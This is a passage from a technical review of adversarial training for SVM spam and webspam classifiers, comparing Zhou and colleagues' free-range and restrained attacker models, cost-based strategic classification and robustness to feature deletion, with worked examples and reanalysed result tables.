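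Training can still produce a constant classifier when $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0$. The attacker can then reach the centroid of the legitimate examples, so every malicious example can get a score at least as low as the centroid's. Because the hinge loss is convex, the average loss of the legitimate examples is at least the loss at their centroid. Setting the weights to zero and the offset to the centroid's score therefore doesn't increase the total loss, and it removes the penalty on the weights.

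Overlap between the classes can have the same effect at lower fractions. Suppose high values of a feature indicate malice, but some malicious examples already lie below the legitimate mean. The attacker leaves these examples where they are, so they lower the feature's weight as much as before, while the attack shrinks the contribution of the examples above the mean. For one normally distributed feature with equal classes and the same allowed fraction for every example, the weight reaches zero at a fraction of 0.92 if the class means are one standard deviation apart, and 0.72 if they are half a standard deviation apart.

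### One feature, then two

In the earlier one-feature example, with class means of 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio at the means is $0.6/1.0=0.6$. In the table, $C_\xi$ is still 1 and the threshold is still halfway between the class means after the attack.

| $C_\delta$ | Allowed fraction at the mean | Malicious mean after attack | Threshold | Legitimate examples flagged | $C_f$ with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
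| 1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 3.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 18.4% | 0.525 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.75 |

On this feature, even the mildest setting of $C_\delta$ in the restrained model has the same effect as $C_f=0.3$ in the free-range model, the highest value that Zhou and colleagues recommend. A designer who expects weaker attacks has to lower $C_\xi$. At $C_\xi=0.5$ and $C_\delta=1$, the threshold is 0.44 and the classifier flags 0.8% of legitimate examples.

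The models differ once there is a second feature that has the same mean in both classes but is correlated with the first feature within each class. If the two features are independent, neither model uses the second. Suppose the second feature has a mean of 0.5, again with a range of 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its correlation with the first is 0.8 within each class, as the length of a message might have with the count of a common word. Subtracting half the second feature from the first reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.1 to 0.067 and leaves the gap between the class means at 0.6.

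A free-range attacker with $C_f=0.3$ can raise the second feature's mean in malicious examples from 0.5 to 0.65, which lowers the average score by another 0.075. A restrained attacker with both constants at 1 can raise the feature only in examples where it is below 0.5, and only up to 0.5, which lowers the average score by only about 0.017. With the threshold again halfway between the means, the classifier trained against the free-range attacker flags 1.7% of legitimate examples, and the one trained against the restrained attacker flags 0.5%. Without the second feature, both flag 3.6%.

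A designer who trains against the free-range attacker benefits from the second feature only if the correlation is above about 0.42, and has to drop it otherwise. A designer who trains against the restrained attacker benefits from about 0.1 upwards. The difference between the two models should grow with the number of such features.

### The dependence on zero

The allowed fraction depends on where zero lies on the feature's scale. For example, with both constants at 1 and a distance of 2 in each case, an attacker can move a feature half of the way from 1 to 3, 92% of the way from 11 to 13, and not at all from −1 towards 1.

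Adding the same number to every value of a feature makes no difference to an ordinary SVM, apart from the offset, or to the free-range model, whose ranges shift with the data. But it can greatly change the restrained model. If the designer in the one-feature example subtracts 0.5 from every value, the class means become −0.3 and 0.3. With both constants at 1, the attacker can't move the malicious mean, and the classifier flags 0.1% of legitimate examples. If the designer adds 1 instead, the allowed fraction at the mean rises to 0.8 and the classifier flags 27%.

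This matters in practice because people often shift features to an overall mean of zero before training an SVM. The two class means then lie on opposite sides of zero for every feature that separates them. With $C_\delta=1$, an attacker at the malicious mean can't move towards the legitimate one, so the result should be close to an ordinary SVM. The artificial data of Zhou and colleagues also lie on both sides of zero, which may be why varying $C_\xi$ with $C_\delta=1$ hardly affected their results on one of these data sets.

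Zero at least has a natural meaning for word counts or sums of money. But at $C_\delta=1$ a spammer still can't add words that his message doesn't already contain, and adding innocent words is one of the most common ways to get past a filter. The formula is also undefined when a word is missing from both the message and the target, so an implementation has to treat that case as no movement.

Zhou and colleagues write that the attacker moves a feature less the further it is from the target. This is true of the move as a share of the distance to the target, but the size of the move often increases. With a target of 4 and both constants at 1, the attacker can lower a value of 8 by 2.7 and a value of 20 by 5.3.

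The formula also doesn't measure how much a change harms the attacker. Deleting "free" may lose a spammer sales, while adding "george" hardly affects him. Yet at the class means, the model lets him move a larger share of the way towards legitimate data on "free" than on "george". Zhou and colleagues suggest separate constants for each feature, which would let a designer correct this. Dividing the distance by the width of the feature's range would remove the dependence on zero, but the designer would again have to choose the range.

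### Attackers who weigh costs against gains

A designer can also model the attacker's gains and penalties directly. Kantarcioglu and Xi explain that the two SVM models instead limit the attacker's capability, which implies that the attacker benefits from every increase in the designer's loss up to that limit. In one of their earlier models, an undetected attack earns a profit of 1, minus a penalty for each unit of change. The attacker moves first and the designer responds with the best classifier.

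They compared three attributes, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a legitimate mean of 1. The malicious means were 3, 3.5 and 4, and the penalties per unit of change were 1, 0.45 and 0. Without an attack, the best classifiers would have error rates of about 16%, 11% and 7%. With the attacker's best response, they had 16%, 13% and 23%. The second attribute was therefore the best under attack, although the third separated the classes most and the first had the highest penalty.

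The spammer modelled by Dalvi and colleagues also weighs costs against gains. They point out that he can ignore messages far above the threshold, because even the most cost-effective change would be too expensive. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) derive the exact range of scores that such an agent will alter when each feature has a fixed cost per unit.

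Applied to spam, their result works as follows. A spammer gains $\beta$ if his message gets through and pays $a_j$ for each unit by which he changes feature $j$. He spends everything on the feature with the highest ratio $|w_j|/a_j$, like the spammer of Lowd and Meek, so the largest reduction he can afford is

$$S(w)=\beta\,\max_j\frac{|w_j|}{a_j}.$$

This attacker alters only the messages that score between 0 and $S(w)$, and he stops as soon as they get through. Suppose he loses 3 for each "free" he deletes and 1 for each "meeting" he adds, and gains 4 for each message delivered. With invented weights of 1 for "free" and −0.5 for "meeting", he can lower a score by up to 2 by adding "meeting" repeatedly. The table compares him with a minimax attacker who lowers every malicious score by 2.

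| Original score | Spammer who weighs costs: final score | Hinge loss | Minimax attacker: final score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | just below 0 | about 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | just below 0 | about 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Both attackers get the same messages past the filter, so its accuracy under attack is the same against either. But minimax training exaggerates the hinge loss on messages that the spammer would give up on or barely change. Since training minimises the hinge loss, this can still move the boundary.

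Replacing the minimax attacker with one who weighs costs is harder than it looks, because his behaviour is discontinuous. As *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) points out, an agent just within reach of the boundary crosses it, while one slightly further away stays put, so a small change in the weights can suddenly change what he does. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) therefore uses a "strategic hinge loss", which for the spam filter becomes

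$$[\,1-y(w\cdot x+b-S(w))\,]_+ .$$

For a malicious example, this loss equals the worst-case hinge loss, so it contains the same exaggeration. It is never higher than the ordinary hinge loss for a legitimate example, because the legitimate sender is assumed to alter his message too.

That assumption comes from applications such as university admissions, where good and bad candidates all want to be accepted. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, if everyone responds this way, making the threshold stricter by $S(w)$ restores every decision the original classifier would have made on unaltered data. Of the candidates who now fall short, only the good ones find it worthwhile to make up the difference.

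A stricter threshold doesn't work for a spam filter if legitimate senders do nothing to get past it. The invented filter would have to block everything that scores −2 or more, and the average legitimate message scores −2. This would stop the spammer but also block a large share of the legitimate mail.

The attacker's costs can also determine the weights. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a linear cost in which savings on one feature can offset the cost of changing another. The attacker can then trade features against each other at no net cost, so the designer might as well use the costs per unit as weights and learn only the threshold from data. For arbitrary costs, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

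They tested the linear version on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features and assumed that a spammer would find it hard to remove links or phone numbers and easy to add words. Their classifier did better than a linear SVM after even a small amount of manipulation, including when they gave it somewhat wrong estimates of how hard each change was. Mixing its weights with those of the SVM often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to manipulation. Rough estimates of difficulty may therefore be good enough, though the researchers chose both the assumed difficulties and the errors in them.

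*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) avoids the discontinuity by giving the attacker a smooth loss and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance he moves an example. He then shifts each example along the weight vector until the penalty for moving it further would exceed the gain. With a logistic loss, for example, he moves even messages that are too far above the threshold to get through.

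They consider minimax training overly pessimistic because a fraudster wants to make money, and his profit is not simply the email provider's loss. But their training problem is generally not convex, so standard solvers may find only a local optimum. The restrained model of Zhou and colleagues describes the attacker's motives much more crudely, but its training problem is convex.

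## The two models compared in experiments

Zhou and colleagues trained SVMs against both attackers on four data sets and then attacked the test data with increasing strength. They conclude that designers do better when they assume the restrained attacker. Their results clearly support this for web pages, but the two models perform almost equally well on Spambase, and the free-range model does better on one of two artificial data sets.

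### Data, baselines and the test attack

The two artificial data sets each have two features and normally distributed classes. The classes are well separated in the first set and overlap in the second. Results for both are averages over 100 runs.

For Spambase, the researchers kept half of the messages for testing and trained on a random tenth of the other half, about 230 messages. The fourth data set, webspam, contains 350,000 web pages. Its 254 features count single bytes, and each page's feature vector has length 1. The researchers again kept half for testing and trained on 3,500 pages. Results for Spambase and webspam are averages over only 10 runs.

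The baselines are a standard SVM and a one-class SVM, which learns the region one class occupies and assigns everything outside it to the other class.

The test attack replaces each malicious example $x$ with

$$x + f\,(x^- - x),$$

where $x^-$ is a randomly chosen legitimate test example and $f$ is the strength of the attack. They tried strengths of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. At $f=0.7$, a spam message in which "free" makes up 3% of the words keeps 0.9%, plus 70% of whatever the legitimate message has. The attacker moves every feature by the same fraction and ignores the classifier's weights.

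At $f=1$ every malicious example becomes a copy of a legitimate one, so any classifier flags the copies about as often as it flags legitimate examples. If it flags a share $r$ of those and a share $p$ of the test data is malicious, its expected accuracy is

$$(1-p)(1-r)+p\,r .$$

When the classes have equal size, this is 0.5 for any $r$, and every method does score 0.500 on the artificial data at full attack strength. That score is due to the attack, so it gives no information about the classifiers. But a score of 0.500 on unaltered data suggests the constant classifier.

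### Artificial data

The table gives accuracies for the well-separated classes, with the free-range model on the left and the restrained model ($C_\xi=1$) on the right. The designer assumes a stronger attacker further down the table. Zhou and colleagues report the standard SVM's accuracy separately for each model.

| $C_f$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | $C_\delta$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
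| SVM | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.502 | SVM | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.505 |
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 | 0.7 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.567 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

The standard SVM puts its boundary about halfway between the classes. An attack with $f=0.5$ moves the average malicious example to that boundary, so the SVM misclassifies about half of the malicious examples and its accuracy falls to 0.75. With $f=0.7$, it misclassifies nearly all of them.

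$C_f=0.5$ and $C_\delta=0.5$ describe attackers of different strength, so comparing the rows of the table directly would be misleading. It makes more sense to compare clean accuracy at settings with similar accuracy under attack. Neither model has a real advantage in this comparison. The classifier scores 0.930 at $f=0.7$ and 0.996 on clean data with $C_f=0.5$, and 0.954 and 0.994 with $C_\delta=0.3$.

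The two models differ in the bottom row. At $C_f=0.9$ the free-range model has become the constant classifier, while the restrained model still scores 0.878. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the restrained model is more consistent across its settings. But they stopped at $C_\delta=0.1$, and at $C_\delta=0$ the restrained model would become the constant classifier too.

For the overlapping classes, they fixed $C_\delta$ at 1 and varied $C_\xi$.

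| $C_f$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | $C_\xi$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.932 | 0.715 | 0.575 | SVM | 0.930 | 0.714 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.718 | 0.575 |
| 0.3 | 0.859 | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.718 | 0.577 |
| 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.638 | 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.578 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.7 | 0.930 | 0.717 | 0.576 |
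| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.932 | 0.719 | 0.575 |

Here the restrained model hardly differs from an ordinary SVM, whatever the value of $C_\xi$. Free-range training with $C_f=0.1$ raises accuracy at $f=0.5$ from 0.715 to 0.771, while the best restrained setting reaches only 0.721. Free-range training lowers accuracy on clean data by 0.004.

The formula for the allowed fraction explains the small gain better than the difficulty of the data, to which Zhou and colleagues attribute it. At $C_\delta=1$ the formula allows no movement across zero, and these data lie on both sides of zero in both features. For many malicious examples, $C_\xi$ therefore scales a movement that is already zero, and training returns almost the same boundary as the SVM. The difficulty of the data can't be the whole explanation, because the free-range model improves on the SVM with the same data.

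A value such as $C_\delta=0.9$ would have let the attacker move these features a little, but Zhou and colleagues didn't report a run with such a value on these data, so their experiments there didn't really test the restrained model.

The free-range model collapses earlier than on the well-separated data because the gap between the class means is smaller relative to the ranges. The scores of about 0.65 at $C_f=0.5$ are probably averages over runs in which training only sometimes collapsed.

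### Spambase and webspam

On Spambase, Zhou and colleagues again set $C_\xi$ to 1 and varied $C_\delta$.

| $C_f$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | $C_\delta$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.680 | SVM | 0.884 | 0.761 | 0.686 |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.766 | 0.720 |
| 0.3 | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.7 | 0.888 | 0.821 | 0.776 |
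| 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.804 |
| 0.7 | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.3 | 0.867 | 0.845 | 0.809 |
| 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.815 |

Both models are much more accurate than the SVM under attack and lose little accuracy on clean data. When their accuracy under attack at $f=0.7$ is 0.804, the free-range model has a clean accuracy of 0.870 and the restrained model 0.874. When it is about 0.815, the free-range model has the higher clean accuracy, 0.859 against 0.836.

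The class averages suggest that signs of legitimate mail such as "george" should be useless long before $C_f=0.3$, yet the free-range model's clean accuracy there is still 0.880. Either signs of spam are enough to classify this mixture of mail, or the researchers used narrower ranges. They don't state the ranges they used for Spambase.

The model also doesn't become the constant classifier at $C_f=0.9$. Judging by the class averages, a word such as "remove" stays useful up to 0.96. A filter that relies on such words and sets a low threshold would also explain why accuracy barely changes between $f=0$ and $f=0.7$, because the attack reduces the frequency of "remove" in a spam message but not to zero.

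On webspam, they fixed $C_\delta$ at 1 and varied $C_\xi$.

| $C_f$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | $C_\xi$ | Clean | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.874 | 0.644 | 0.534 | SVM | 0.871 | 0.659 | 0.512 |
| 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.699 | 0.552 |
| 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.643 | 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.597 |
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.641 |
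| 0.7 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.7 | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.663 |
| 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.671 |

The restrained model clearly does better here. The free-range model with $C_f=0.3$ and the restrained model with $C_\xi=0.5$ both have an accuracy of about 0.64 at $f=0.7$, but on clean data the free-range model scores 0.760 and the restrained model 0.855. For each of the first three free-range settings, at least one restrained setting is more accurate on clean data and at both attack strengths.

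The repeated 0.606 is the accuracy of the constant classifier, which labels every page as spam, the larger class. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so at $f=0.7$ it beats the SVM and several of the more lightly trained models. The best restrained setting is only 0.065 more accurate at that strength. A designer who looked only at accuracy under attack might choose a classifier that ignores its input.

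Two properties of the data probably help the restrained model. First, most pages contain the common bytes, so a malicious page and the legitimate centroid both have positive values for them, and the attacker can move even at $C_\delta=1$. Second, real vectors have a length of 1 and can't be large in every feature, but the free-range attacker can raise the values of many rare bytes at once. The designer who trains against this attacker gives up useful evidence to guard against pages that cannot exist.

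Results for attacks with $f=0.3$ follow the same pattern. On webspam, these attacks reduce the SVM's accuracy to 0.769, while the restrained model with $C_\xi=0.3$ scores 0.837. On Spambase, the SVM falls to about 0.81, and the free-range model with $C_f=0.3$ scores 0.864.

The tables omit the one-class SVM, which did worse than the standard SVM on every data set at $f=0.3$, 0.5 and 0.7. On unaltered data it matched the standard SVM on both artificial sets, but scored only 0.695 on Spambase and about 0.685 on webspam.

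### False alarms and missed spam

Zhou and colleagues don't report errors separately for each class, but their results at full attack strength ($f=1$) allow a rough estimate. Let $r$ be the share of legitimate examples that the classifier flags. Spam makes up 39.4% of Spambase, so accuracy at $f=1$ should be $0.606-0.212r$. Spam makes up 60.6% of webspam, so the formula there is $0.394+0.212r$. Once we solve for $r$, we can use the clean accuracy to estimate the share of unaltered spam that the classifier misses.

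| Data set | Training | Accuracy at $f=1$ | Legitimate examples flagged | Unaltered spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | SVM | 0.586 | 9% | 16% |
| Spambase | $C_f=0.5$ | 0.591 | 7% | 22% |
| Spambase | $C_f=0.9$ | 0.598 | 4% | 39% |
| Spambase | $C_\delta=0.5$ | 0.586 | 9% | 17% |
| Spambase | $C_\delta=0.1$ | 0.597 | 4% | 35% |
| Webspam | SVM | 0.427 | 16% | 11% |
| Webspam | $C_f=0.1$ | 0.463 | 33% | 10% |
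| Webspam | $C_f=0.3$ | 0.436 | 20% | 27% |
| Webspam | $C_\xi=0.5$ | 0.454 | 28% | 6% |
| Webspam | $C_\xi=0.9$ | 0.478 | 40% | 4% |

The estimates are imprecise because an error of 0.005 in the accuracy changes the share of false alarms by more than two percentage points. For example, the second SVM run on Spambase gives 7% instead of 9%. The free-range estimates on webspam also vary erratically.

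Even so, noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the two data sets. On webspam, stronger restrained training flags more legitimate pages. On Spambase, strong training of either kind misses far more spam and, if anything, flags fewer legitimate messages. As the assumed attacker grows stronger, training moves towards the constant classifier, which gives every item the label of the larger class. A "paranoid" filter may therefore let more spam through on Spambase. A designer who wants a particular balance of errors would have to weight the two classes, which Zhou and colleagues leave for future work.

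### The weight of the evidence

The paper gives no standard errors, but the repeated SVM results give a rough idea of the noise. Under the same attack, the SVM scored 0.742 and 0.761 on Spambase at $f=0.5$, and 0.534 and 0.512 on webspam at $f=0.7$. Differences of about 0.02 between the two models on these data sets therefore mean little. The restrained model's lead of 0.095 in clean accuracy on webspam is much larger than that, and so is the free-range model's lead of 0.05 on the overlapping data, where the SVM results agree to within 0.001 at the same attack strength.

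Zhou and colleagues ran the baselines in Weka, a general machine-learning package, and their own models in CVX. They don't report the value of the SVM constant $C$. Some of the difference between the SVM and their models could therefore come from the software or its settings. Running their program with $C_f=0$ would have been a better control. The overlapping data provide a partial check. Restrained training should be close to an ordinary SVM there, and the two programs agree to within 0.007.

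The test attack is a more serious problem. It was designed to match neither attack model, to avoid biasing the results. But it is much like the restrained attack, because the attacker moves straight towards a chosen legitimate example and never beyond it. Averaged over the random targets, he moves each example a fraction $f$ of the way to the legitimate centroid, which is the target the restrained classifiers trained against. None of the tests includes a spammer who adds far more innocent words to his message than any ordinary email contains. Training with the free-range model prepares a classifier for that attack, so a fair comparison would need to include it.

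The test attacker also ignores the weights, so the attacked accuracy in these tables is higher than worst-case accuracy. An attacker who knew the weights would not move the features whose movement raises his score, and he would get more examples past the classifier.

The researchers later made two claims about these results, one stronger than the other. In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) write that assuming restrained attacks gives outstanding performance however severe the real attacks are. In the slides for the tutorial *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*, Kantarcioglu and Xi call the restrained model a "targeted attack" and claim only that adversarial SVMs resist "modest attacks" better than other SVMs. The tables support the weaker claim. On the overlapping data at $f=0.7$, for example, no restrained setting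 gets above 0.578.

### Replications and related tests

There seems to be no published replication of these tables. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, call the 2012 paper the only earlier work on adversarial training for SVMs. But they describe its training problem as one that limits the Euclidean length of each change and lets the attacker alter both classes. That problem differs from both the free-range and restrained models, so results for it can't confirm or contradict the 2012 figures.

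The Computational Economics Research Lab at Washington University in St. Louis published the adlib library as *Adversarial Machine Learning Library (AML)* (2016). It offers game-theoretic "learner and adversary modules" under an open licence, but its description doesn't name the two models. It requires version 0.4 of CVXPY, a Python package for convex programs, and was last changed in October 2018, according to the software index ecosyste.ms (*Game-Theoretic Adversarial Machine Learning Library*). Anyone repeating the experiments might find it easier to write the two quadratic programs from scratch.

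*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent support for limiting the attacker. Benfield and colleagues train a logistic regression classifier against an attacker with his own loss function. If several changes serve him equally well, the designer assumes he will choose the one that hurts the classifier most. In an earlier version of this model, the attacker could produce any data. Benfield and colleagues start him with real messages and require each altered message to stay similar to the original.

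Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of the original message and the attacker's version. In one example, the original spam message warns that an account "has been compromised". A paraphrase has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and gives the attacker a loss of 0.869, while a string of meaningless letters has a similarity of 0.735 and a loss of 0.443. An unrestricted attacker would send the meaningless string because its loss is lower, but a minimum similarity of 0.9 rules it out.

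Benfield and colleagues report that the classifier trained against the bounded attacker does better on average. This supports the general argument against training with unrestricted attackers, but it doesn't favour the restrained model over a free-range model with a moderate setting. Their unrestricted attacker is closer to $C_f=1$ than to the values below 0.5 that did well in 2012. Their bounded attacker, unlike the restrained model's, has no legitimate target and can move in any direction as long as it stays close to its original message.

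### Setting the constants

Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping $C_f$ at 0.3 or below and, for the restrained model, using $C_\delta\le0.5$ or $C_\xi\ge0.5$. They suggest cross-validation (training on part of the data and checking the result on the rest) to decide which of the two restrained constants to vary. Judging by their tables, the cross-validation should include simulated attacks, because on clean data alone every value of $C_\xi$ looks equally good for the overlapping classes, although none gives any real protection.

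The recommended limits are only a rough guide. On Spambase, raising $C_f$ from 0.3 to 0.5 gains 0.032 at $f=0.7$ and loses 0.010 on clean data, so a limit of 0.3 is too low there. On webspam, $C_f=0.3$ already loses 0.114 compared with the SVM. On the well-separated data, $C_\delta=0.1$ follows the recommendation but loses 0.122.

Setting $C_f$ to the strength of the expected attack tends to prepare the classifier for too strong an attack. If the ranges cover the test data, the free-range attacker at $C_f=f$ could make any test attack of strength $f$, but the worst change he could make is much more damaging. At $f=0.7$ the best values of $C_f$ were 0.5 on the well-separated data, 0.3 on the overlapping data, 0.7 on Spambase and 0.5 on webspam.

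The right setting also depends on the share $q$ of spam that arrives altered. Overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times clean accuracy plus $q$ times attacked accuracy. The table compares four settings with the SVM in the same set of results and gives the value of $q$ above which adversarial training has higher overall accuracy.

| Data set | Training | Attack | Loss on clean data | Gain under attack | Training pays above |
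|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | $C_f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | 0.011 | 0.124 | 8% |
| Spambase | $C_\delta=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | 0.010 | 0.118 | 8% |
| Webspam | $C_f=0.3$ | $f=0.7$ | 0.114 | 0.109 | 51% |
| Webspam | $C_\xi=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ | 0.016 | 0.129 | 11% |

The Spambase figures are uncertain because the losses on clean data are no larger than the noise. Still, on three of the four rows, a designer who expects even a modest share of altered spam should train the classifier for it. The free-range model makes sense on webspam only if about half of the spammers attack at this strength.

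### Several types of attacker

A designer may know that some attackers are aggressive and others mild, but not which kind he will face. Zhou and colleagues' 2019 survey describes a method for this case that Zhou and Kantarcioglu published in 2016. The method uses Stackelberg games at two levels. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

At the lower level, the designer trains a separate classifier against each type of attacker. The types might differ in how aggressively they alter data, or in whether they alter only malicious examples or both classes. At the upper level, the designer assigns each classifier a probability and draws one at random to label each input. The attackers know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and each chooses his best response. The designer picks the probabilities that give him the best expected result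 over the types he might face. Solving such a game exactly is NP-hard in general, but a 2008 method by Paruchuri and colleagues reduces it to a mixed-integer linear program that solvers can often handle.

Randomising between classifiers doesn't help against an attack that doesn't depend on the designer's choice, because the mixture's accuracy is the average of the classifiers' accuracies. On Spambase, choosing between $C_f=0.1$ and $C_f=0.7$ with equal probability would give an accuracy of about 0.871 on clean data and 0.786 at $f=0.7$. The classifier with $C_f=0.5$ scores 0.870 and 0.804.

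Choosing between filters at random helps when the attacker adapts. Suppose one filter blocks messages containing "free", another blocks messages containing "remove", and a spammer who uses both words can delete only one. He can get past either filter if he knows which one he faces, but if the designer tosses a coin to choose the filter for each message, half of the spammer's messages are blocked. A single filter that blocked both words would stop him every time, but it would also block legitimate messages that contain either one.

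*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* extends the nested approach to deep networks that classify images. In all these games, the designer assumes that every attacker responds optimally. According to the 2019 survey, an equilibrium strategy can do considerably worse against opponents who play badly than a strategy that exploits their mistakes, but underestimating an opponent is unwise.

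## Attackers who may change a few features without limit

Zhou and colleagues model attackers who can change every feature of a message at once, but each only by a limited amount. A spammer may instead leave most of the message unchanged and insert a single word hundreds of times.

If a feature has no range limit, a linear classifier that gives it any weight at all cannot withstand this. Take a malicious example with the score $S=w\cdot x+b$ and a feature $j$ whose weight is not zero. The attacker adds

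$$d_j=-\frac{S+1}{w_j}$$

to that feature, and the score becomes −1. In the invented filter, where "meeting" has a weight of −0.5, eight uses of the word bring the spam message from 3 down to −1. Shrinking the weight to −0.01 only raises the number to 400. A larger change lowers the score further, so the worst-case hinge loss of every malicious example is infinite, and minimax training returns the constant classifier.

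If an attacker can replace one feature of an example in either class, any linear classifier with at least one nonzero weight has an error of 1, because the attacker can reverse the classifier's label for every example. The constant classifier has an error of 1/2 when the classes are equally common, so it is the best linear classifier against this attacker. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) write in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that every linear classifier has an error of 1/2 in this setting, but by their own definition of error this is true only of the constant classifier.

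To make further progress, a designer has to either restrict how the attacker can change the chosen features or use a nonlinear classifier.

### Deleting a fixed number of features

The opponent of Globerson and Roweis can only set features to zero. Feature $j$ contributes $y_iw_jx_{ij}$ to the margin of example $i$, and deleting the feature removes exactly that amount. The most damaging choice is to delete the features with the $K$ largest contributions, so the worst-case hinge loss is

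$$[\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_i\,]_+,\qquad s_i=\text{the sum of the }K\text{ largest values of }y_iw_jx_{ij}.$$

The offset is a constant feature that the opponent cannot delete. With $K=1$, he deletes "free" from the invented spam message, and its score falls from 3 to −1, which gives a loss of 2. He deletes "meeting" from the average legitimate message, which raises its score from −2 to −1 and causes no loss.

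The duality step described earlier turns this into the training problem

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,t,z,v}\quad & \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i[\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+t_i\,]_+\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t_i\ \ge\ Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\\
& z_i+v_{ij}\ \ge\ y_iw_jx_{ij},\qquad v_{ij}\ge0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The variable $z_i$ is a threshold counted once for each of the $K$ deletions, and $v_{ij}$ covers any amount by which a contribution exceeds it. For contributions of 4, 2 and 1 and two deletions, a threshold of 2 gives $2\times2+2=6$, the sum of the two largest contributions. Thresholds of 0 and 3 both give 7. As printed, the program allows negative $z_i$, which forces the opponent to delete exactly $K$ features even when some of them count against the correct label. Requiring $z_i\ge0$ would let the opponent delete fewer.

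The same step works for an attacker who can set $K$ features of a malicious example anywhere in their ranges. Each feature's contribution is then the reduction in score that it allows. Limiting the number of features can keep the classifier useful where training against an attacker who can change every feature would make it useless. For example, if ten words each appear once in every spam message and never in a legitimate one, they still separate the classes after the attacker alters nine of them.

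### Why the weight spreads out

An invented example with four features shows how training against deletion changes the weights. Every malicious example has the values (3, 1, 1, 1) and every legitimate one (−3, −1, −1, −1). An ordinary SVM that scores them 1 and −1 uses the weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The first feature supplies three quarters of the score, so deleting it lowers a malicious example's score from 1 to 0.25.

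If a designer wants a score of at least 1 after any single deletion, the smallest weights that achieve it are 1/9, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The strongest feature has the smallest weight, and each feature now contributes 1/3, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over another. However, the margin on unaltered data, measured from the boundary to the points that score 1, falls from 3.5 to 1.7.

Globerson and Roweis tested their classifier on artificial data with 20 features. A logistic rule set the labels, with a weight of 5 on the first feature and −2 on each of the others. They trained on complete data with $K=1$, then deleted the first feature from test examples with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. The standard SVM's error rose with that probability, while the robust classifier's stayed roughly constant. In training, the opponent had deleted the first feature from every positive example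 that contained it, so the robust classifier had learned not to rely on that feature.

They also separated pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The robust classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM. The best $K$ was much smaller than the number of deleted pixels, because random deletions do less harm than deliberate ones. For fours and sevens with 50 pixels deleted, for example, it was 25. A designer who expects to lose features at random should therefore set $K$ well below the expected number of losses.

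On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 word features, the robust classifier beat the SVM until about 20 features were missing. After that, both had the same error rate as a classifier that always predicts the same class. On Spambase, the robust classifier beat the SVM even when no features were deleted.

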